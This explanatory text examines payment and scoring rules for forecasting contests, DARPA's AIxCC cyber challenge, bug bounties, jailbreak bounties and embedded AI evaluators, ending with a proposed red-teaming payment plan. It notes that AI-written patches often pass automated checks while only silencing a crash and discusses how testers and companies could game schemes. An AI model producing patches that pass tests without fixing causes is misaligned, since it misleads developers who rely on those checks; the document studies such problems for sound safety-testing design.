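The proofs that honesty is the best strategy assume that each contestant acts alone. In an ordinary contest with one question, two partners can agree to share the prize and report 0% and 100%, so that one of them gets a perfect score whatever happens. ELF makes this a bad plan because a terrible score hurts the pair more than a perfect one helps.

But the ELF formula gives partners another way to gain by coordinating their reports. Suppose two of ten forecasters believe 50% and 90%. If both report 70%, their combined chance of winning rises by about 0.7 percentage points whether or not the event happens, because two errors with the same total have a smaller sum of squares when they are equal. The average forecast doesn't change, but the sponsor no longer learns that the two disagreed.

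Duplicate accounts are a larger problem. Exact copies hardly help when the highest score wins, but under ELF each copy gets its own chance, even if its forecasts are poor. Suppose one of 20 forecasters enters ten accounts that all report 50%. If those accounts score 0.75 on average and everyone else averages 0.84, one of the ten will win 32% of the time. A single account reporting 50% would win about 5% of the time. Multiplicative Weights also gives every copy its own chance.

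Copies can corrupt WOMAC in another way. In a contest with 200 entries, the top 5% is about ten accounts. If someone were accurate enough to get ten identical accounts into that group, each account would be scored against an average that is nine-tenths their own forecast, which would reduce the squared error by a factor of about 100.

Organisers therefore have to control who enters. For its spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, which had a $58,000 prize pool, Metaculus allowed each user one bot that could win money. Bot makers also had to let Metaculus staff inspect their code.

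### Why contests keep the old rule

The table compares the rules, assuming that contestants care only about the money.

| Rule | Is honesty the best strategy? | Does the best forecaster win? | Random draw? | Do exact copies of an account help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every score | Yes | Everyone gets paid | No | Yes |
| Highest score wins | No | Fairly often with few entrants | No | Hardly |
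| ELF | Yes | Slightly more often than anyone else | Yes | Yes |
| I-ELF | Yes, if questions are independent | Only with very many questions | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplicative Weights | Approximately, if dependence is limited | Only with many questions | Yes | Yes |
| WOMAC | Not proved | Probably more often than with ordinary scores | No | Yes, if accurate |

As of 2025, Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no significant competition that had used either ELF or the rules of Frongillo and colleagues. Witkowski and colleagues note that an ordinary spreadsheet can run both of their lotteries, so difficulty is not a convincing explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the lack of use to randomness, because organisers want the same forecasts and outcomes always to produce the same winner. It would be awkward to announce that the most accurate of 500 contestants had lost a draw to someone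 in 300th place. Contestants would also have to trust that the draw was fair.

Organisers may also see no problem with the old rule. Monroe and colleagues attribute its popularity partly to the belief that people will be honest if there are enough questions, which is roughly true in some contests. When Metaculus redesigned its prizes in 2024, Sylvain listed five criteria for choosing among the options: simplicity, how much money should go to the top, how to treat latecomers (two criteria), and whether easy questions would change the prizes. All the options used a proper score, but none of the criteria addressed how the way the money was divided might affect honesty.

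Lotteries might be easier to introduce where nobody expects the contest to identify the best forecaster. For play-money prediction markets, Witkowski and colleagues suggest a lottery for a single prize, in which each trader's chance of winning is proportional to their final balance. They cite *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), which examined markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. An employer running such a market usually wants to know whether a project will be late, not which employee forecasts best.

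Even then, the organiser would have to be careful about publishing a ranking. If employers use it to offer jobs to the top scorers, contestants will still have a reason to exaggerate, even though a lottery determines who gets the money.

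## How can safety testers be paid for careful and honest work?

Testers have to find a danger before anyone can estimate its probability, and a sponsor usually can't watch them search. The sponsor pays for what they submit, so it needs a rule that penalizes careless submissions without discouraging useful ones. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wrote such a rule for a contest that ended in 2025, and the records show how seven teams responded.

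### DARPA's price for a wrong answer

In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, in which seven systems worked on 48 scored challenges over about 143 hours. Several of the paper's researchers had competed, some on the winning team. First place paid $4 million, second $3 million and third $1.5 million, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

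The organisers' scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), sets out the points.

| Submission | Points at the start | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw (an input that crashes the program) | 2 | 1 |
| Patch that removes a flaw and breaks nothing else | 6 | 3 |
| Correct verdict on a warning that may be a false alarm | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle that links findings about the same flaw | Up to 7, or a deduction if a link is wrong | Depends on the findings |

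Zhang and colleagues explain that the weights reflect how much work each submission saves a software developer. Submissions earned fewer points as time passed, which rewarded speed. On a six-hour challenge, spending another half hour checking a patch lowered its score by a quarter of a point.

To discourage carelessness, the organisers multiplied each challenge's score by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate.

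| Accurate share | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 75% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% |

The organisers wanted the multiplier to cancel out any gain from wrong submissions, but it seems too weak to do so. Suppose a system has earned 12 points from three accurate submissions by proving a flaw, patching it and linking the two. Just before the deadline, it can guess at a patch for another suspected flaw, and the patch is worth 3 points if right.

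| Wrong submissions so far | Cost of one more | Chance of being right needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 points | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.26 points | 8% |
| 2 | 0.44 points | 12% |
| 3 | 0.53 points | 14% |

In this example, the required chance never rises much above 14%, so a patch with a one-in-seven chance of being right is worth sending however many others have failed. The developer might not think it worthwhile to read seven patches to find a good one.

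If DARPA had multiplied the score directly by r, the first wrong patch would have lowered the score by 3 points, and a guess would have needed an even chance of success to be worth submitting. That would have discouraged some useful attempts too. Zhang and colleagues say the curve was meant to allow experimentation.

### How the finalists responded

Most teams were more cautious than this arithmetic required. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), based on interviews before the results came out, reports that three teams never submitted a patch without a proof of the flaw. One of them, Team Atlanta, switched off its system's ability to submit patches without one. Theori, a security company, allowed its system up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a proof.

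The next table combines final scores and accuracy figures from *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), with patch counts and penalties from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Final score | Accurate submissions | Inaccurate patches | Points lost to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 6 of 37 | 0.1% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 5 of 24 | 0.3% |
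| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 43 of 63 | 7.2% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 46 of 60 | 8.1% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 0 of 11 | 0.1% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 1 of 4 | 0.3% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 2 of 3 | 10.7% |

Before the penalty, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits 220. The penalty put Theori in third place, which cost it $1.5 million. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* lists accuracy as one of the keys to its success.

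Zhang and colleagues trace most of Theori's errors to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. These bursts probably happened because the system produced patches in parallel without removing duplicates, so the errors weren't all deliberate gambles. But the reward for speed may have contributed to them, since Theori (2025) says it started work on patches and proofs at the same time to reduce delay.

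The penalty was large enough to decide a close race, and it apparently made several teams careful. But it was too small to account for the time reviewers would lose to inaccurate patches. Theori kept 93% of its points even though more than two thirds of its patches were inaccurate. We also can't tell from the scores how much teams gained from caution, because the largest differences between them came from systems that crashed or stalled.

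Teams also adapted to the accuracy count, which didn't penalise repeated proofs of the same flaw. The organisers scored only the last proof of each flaw, so resubmitting could lose a team some points for lateness, but every team still sent new proofs as soon as it had them. After a memory failure, Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. DARPA's computers could sort those automatically, but human review would have cost $43,000 if each report cost $36 to triage.

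### Paying for each improvement

Another approach is to pay contributors according to how much they improve a measured result. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies contests in which the organiser publishes each improvement immediately and everyone can build on it, such as contests to train a language model faster or speed up a piece of code.

Suppose Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4, and Alice then raises it to 14. A copier takes Alice's work, raises the score by another 0.01 and finishes first. A $1,000 winner's prize would go to the copier. If the organiser instead pays $100 for each point of improvement, Carol earns $400, Alice $1,000 and the copier $1.

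Zanolini and Le call this a per-step rule. Its general form pays

Φ(b) − Φ(a)

for raising the score from a to b, where Φ is a price curve that the organiser fixes in advance. Alice can't earn more by dividing her work into smaller steps, because the payments always add up to Φ(14) − Φ(4). Nor does a second account help her. With rank prizes of $600 and $400, by contrast, she could submit her two steps under different names and take both. Zanolini and Le prove that, when scores are exact, only per-step rules resist both splitting and merging steps, among all rules that look only at a step's start and end.

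They also replayed the record of one part of a real $20,000 contest. One solver could have turned a $6,000 prize into $9,600 by using two names, though nobody has accused them of this. Someone who copied the best final entry and improved it by the smallest step in the record would have won all $20,000 under winner-take-all and $2.48 under the per-step rule.

A developer could apply the idea to a jailbreak bounty by paying a fixed amount for each additional forbidden question that a method gets the model to answer. But the developer would not want to publish each improvement for others to build on. A tester would also earn nothing for an unrelated jailbreak that gets the model to answer the same number of questions, although the developer would have to fix both.

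### Luck and the case for a fee

The per-step rule works less well when the score varies from one test to the next, as an attack success rate does. In Zanolini and Le's experiments with a small language model, a change that only renamed a variable passed a single-run check 8 times out of 20. At their example price, those eight passes would have earned $8,480.

More testing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zanolini and Le prove that, with bell-curve noise, any rule that pays for real improvements and never takes money back must also pay something, on average, for useless changes. This is because a useless change might get, by luck, any score that a real improvement might get.

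They therefore propose charging a fee for every submission, equal to the average amount a useless change would earn by luck. In their simulated contest, a useless change has a 16% chance of being accepted. The organiser measures accepted changes again before paying, and some useless ones get lucky a second time, so the average payment for an accepted useless change is about $390. The fee is 16% of that, or about $62.

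The simulation had a $20,000 budget and one participant who submitted 100 useless changes. That participant made an average of $16,707 if the organiser based payment on the same measurements it had used to accept changes, $6,172 if it measured again, and roughly nothing if it also charged the fee.

The fee cost honest contributors in the simulation about $124 each, out of average earnings of $1,005, and people with small improvements could lose money. The fee also has to match the noise. When the useless changes were twice as noisy as the organiser had planned for, their author still made $10,036. Because the rule doesn't cap total payments, the organiser went over budget in about 35% of the simulated contests.

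### Deposits on bug reports

In a bug bounty, most of the waste comes from reports that cost almost nothing to send. A $1 report for a $1,000 bounty is worth sending if it has more than a 0.1% chance of being valid. A company can raise that threshold by asking for a deposit and keeping it if the report is invalid. With bounty B, reporting cost c and deposit D, a report with probability p of being valid earns on average

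pB − c − (1 − p)D

so the break-even probability is (c + D)/(B + D). A $50 deposit raises it from 0.1% to 51/1,050, or about 4.9%.

| Cost of making the report | No deposit | $50 deposit | $50 fee, never returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| $20 | 2% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| $200 | 20% | 23.8% | 25.0% |

The deposit barely changes the decision of a researcher who has already spent $200 worth of time, but it makes checking a doubtful finding pay better than sending it unchecked. In the earlier example, an AI tool's finding had a 5% chance of being valid, and a reporter earned $49 on average by sending it unchecked and about $30 by checking it first. With the deposit, sending it unchecked would earn only $1.50 on average, while checking would still earn about $30. A deposit of just over $20 would be enough to make checking pay better.

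Zanolini and Le prefer a fee to a deposit for their contests because they consider deposits costly and because people can abandon an identity that was free to create instead of paying what they owe. This is less of a problem in a bug bounty where the company collects the deposit before reading the report.

A deposit can also be too high. Suppose a company gains $10,000 from learning about a flaw, pays a $1,000 bounty for it and spends $36 on reading each report. It should want to read any report with more than a 0.4% chance of being valid, and a deposit of about $3 would set that threshold. A $50 deposit would deter many reports worth reading, unless reviewers were too busy to read them anyway.

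The deposit is most likely to deter people who can't spare $50, can't easily send money abroad, or don't trust the company to judge fairly. These may include students and researchers in poorer countries, who might also value the bounty most. Honest reporters can lose deposits too. In curl's early paid years, more reports described ordinary bugs than vulnerabilities, and many of the people who sent those bug reports had found something real.

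A company could exempt people with a good record, but that doesn't help newcomers. It could also keep a free queue that reviewers read when they have time, but an urgent warning might wait there for weeks.

Deposits also give the company a bad incentive. If every report had exactly the threshold 4.9% chance of being valid, the company would receive about 21 reports for each valid one. It would keep about $980 in deposits and spend about $740 on triage, so it would profit from rejections. Giving forfeited deposits to charity would remove that profit, and an outside arbiter could settle disputes over the bounty itself.

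### Paying for a search that finds nothing

None of these rules pays a tester who searches carefully and finds no flaw. Gray Swan's shared pool spread money beyond the top ranks, but it paid only for successful attacks. A sponsor who wants null results reported has to pay testers for the search itself, for example at an hourly rate for work that follows an agreed plan.

In the final of AIxCC, DARPA's AI cybersecurity contest, each team received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models, whatever its system found. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. The contest also paid teams for one kind of negative finding, correctly judging that a warning was a false alarm.

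Five of the 13 warnings in the final were false. Trail of Bits' system gave a verdict only when it had proof of a matching flaw, so it could not identify false warnings. It gave a verdict on one warning, while the 42-b3yond-6ug system gave verdicts on all 13 and got ten right.

Paying testers to search for flaws is useful only if the sponsor can tell what they did. Zhang and colleagues often couldn't determine whether an AIxCC system had missed a flaw because it lacked the ability or because it had broken down. The organisers had collected activity data mainly for live monitoring and scoring, and teams chose which records to upload. The researchers recommend logging intermediate results and decisions in future contests.

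A log for safety testing should at least record the version of the model, the methods tried, the number of attempts and the time spent. But a long log doesn't show that the tester was skilled. A better way to measure skill is to plant known weaknesses in the system and check whether testers find them.

AIxCC's organisers planted most of the flaws, so they could see what each system missed. Team Atlanta's system found 43 of the 70 planted flaws, or 61%. Suppose a jailbreak tester finds 61% of planted weaknesses and no real ones. Someone who had put the chance of a similar real weakness at 50% should then lower it to about 28%. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted weaknesses resemble real ones.

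If a finding earns far more than a null result, testers again have a reason to exaggerate, but if both earn the same, a lazy tester can report that everything is fine without checking. A flat payment with a modest bonus for findings is a reasonable compromise. It also gives testers less reason to neglect unrewarded tasks, the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom identified.

### Assessors inside the company

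Some testers now work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

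In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An embedded assessor can produce something worth publishing without winning a race or finding a flaw. They can also see evidence that no bounty hunter could get. When METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

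Assessors depend on the developer for access, so those who want to be invited back may soften their conclusions. This pressure will probably be greatest when the danger is serious. The developer can also choose assessors it expects to be sympathetic. Delays can matter too, because a warning that appears two months after a model's release comes too late to influence the decision to release it.

METR has found some ways to show readers how much it depends on a company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes the pilot, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR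 tries to mark the conclusions that rely on this private evidence. METR (2026) also published the original review and an appendix explaining the differences.

These disclosures help with redactions but not with the choice of assessor. Assessors would be more independent if they had a fixed term that the developer couldn't end early, or if they were paid from a fund that several developers contributed to.

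### A plan for $100,000

The following plan is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. Suppose a company has $100,000 to examine a model's safeguards over five weeks. It hires ten testers to do this and an outside organisation to review their work.

| Part | Most it can cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Retainer | $50,000 | 50 hours of logged search by each tester at $100 an hour, whatever they find |
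| Distinct findings | $25,000 | $500 for each separate weakness that a reviewer can reproduce, with up to five paid reports per tester |
| Audits | $20,000 | 100 random checks of work sessions at $100 each, and 50 attempts to reproduce findings at $200 each |
| Stated probabilities | $5,000 | Up to $100 per report for a good estimate of the chance that the finding will replicate |

The last part uses a proper scoring rule. With each report, the tester states a probability y that the reviewer will reproduce the finding, and then receives

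$100 × (2xy − y²)

where x is 1 if the reviewer succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the tester believes the probability is p, honesty earns $100 × p² on average, and any other report earns less. A tester who honestly states 90% gains $99 if the finding replicates and loses $81 if it doesn't, for an average gain of $81. The company takes any losses out of the tester's other earnings.

A careful tester with three separate findings, each 90% likely to replicate, would earn about $6,600. Someone who searched equally carefully and found nothing would earn $5,000.

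The easiest way to cheat on the retainer is to invent hours, so each tester logs ten hours a week in four equal sessions. The reviewer checks two at random, and the company withholds that week's $1,000 if either is fake. Faking one session saves $250 worth of work but has a 50% chance of costing the tester $1,000. The checks work only if the reviewer can recognise a fake. If the reviewer misses half of the fakes it checks, a tester who fakes a whole week still gets paid a quarter of the time, earning $250 on average for doing nothing.

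Testers could also fill real sessions with pointless automated attempts. Planted weaknesses would expose some of this, because a tester who only repeats old prompts should find few of them. But testers might then look for signs that a weakness was planted. The AIxCC organisers anticipated this and banned systems from searching for traces of who wrote a piece of code.

Paying per finding encourages testers to present one weakness as several, so the reviewer should count two reports as one finding if the same repair would stop both. When testers find the same weakness independently, they share the $500, and the overlap helps the company estimate how many weaknesses remain. Two friends can exploit the sharing by both submitting a weakness that only one of them found. If a stranger also found it, the friends together get $333 instead of $250.

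The $500 also encourages testers to look for weaknesses that are quick to find rather than rare and dangerous ones, so the company should reserve some of the retainer hours for particular dangers. A tester who has submitted all five paid reports has no financial reason to write a sixth. The contract could require testers to list every suspected weakness in the log, but a busy tester might still leave some out.

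Reviewers can cheat by approving everything or by relying on automated tests. Zhang and colleagues had experts read AI-written patches that had passed every automated check. The experts found that 38% of those from Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, were wrong, as were 46% of those from a much simpler agent. Some of the wrong patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. To catch such cheating, a second reviewer could repeat a random tenth of the reviews, and the company could slip in a few reports that it knows to be false.

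The payment for probabilities is too small to keep testers honest when exaggerating could help them earn the $500. A tester who believes 60% but states 90% loses only $9 on average. If the confident report made the reviewer try harder and raised the chance of success by 2 percentage points, the tester would gain $10 on average. Reviewers therefore shouldn't see the probability until they have finished. This payment formula gives nothing to a tester who submits nonsense and states a probability of zero, whereas the ordinary quadratic rule would pay the full $100.

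Finally, the company can game its own plan. It could reject valid findings to save money, which is why the outside reviewer decides which findings are valid. It could also stop the programme after a week with few findings, or publish the results only if they are flattering. Before testing starts, it should commit to a minimum number of hours and to publishing the hours worked, the share of planted weaknesses found and the number of real ones found.
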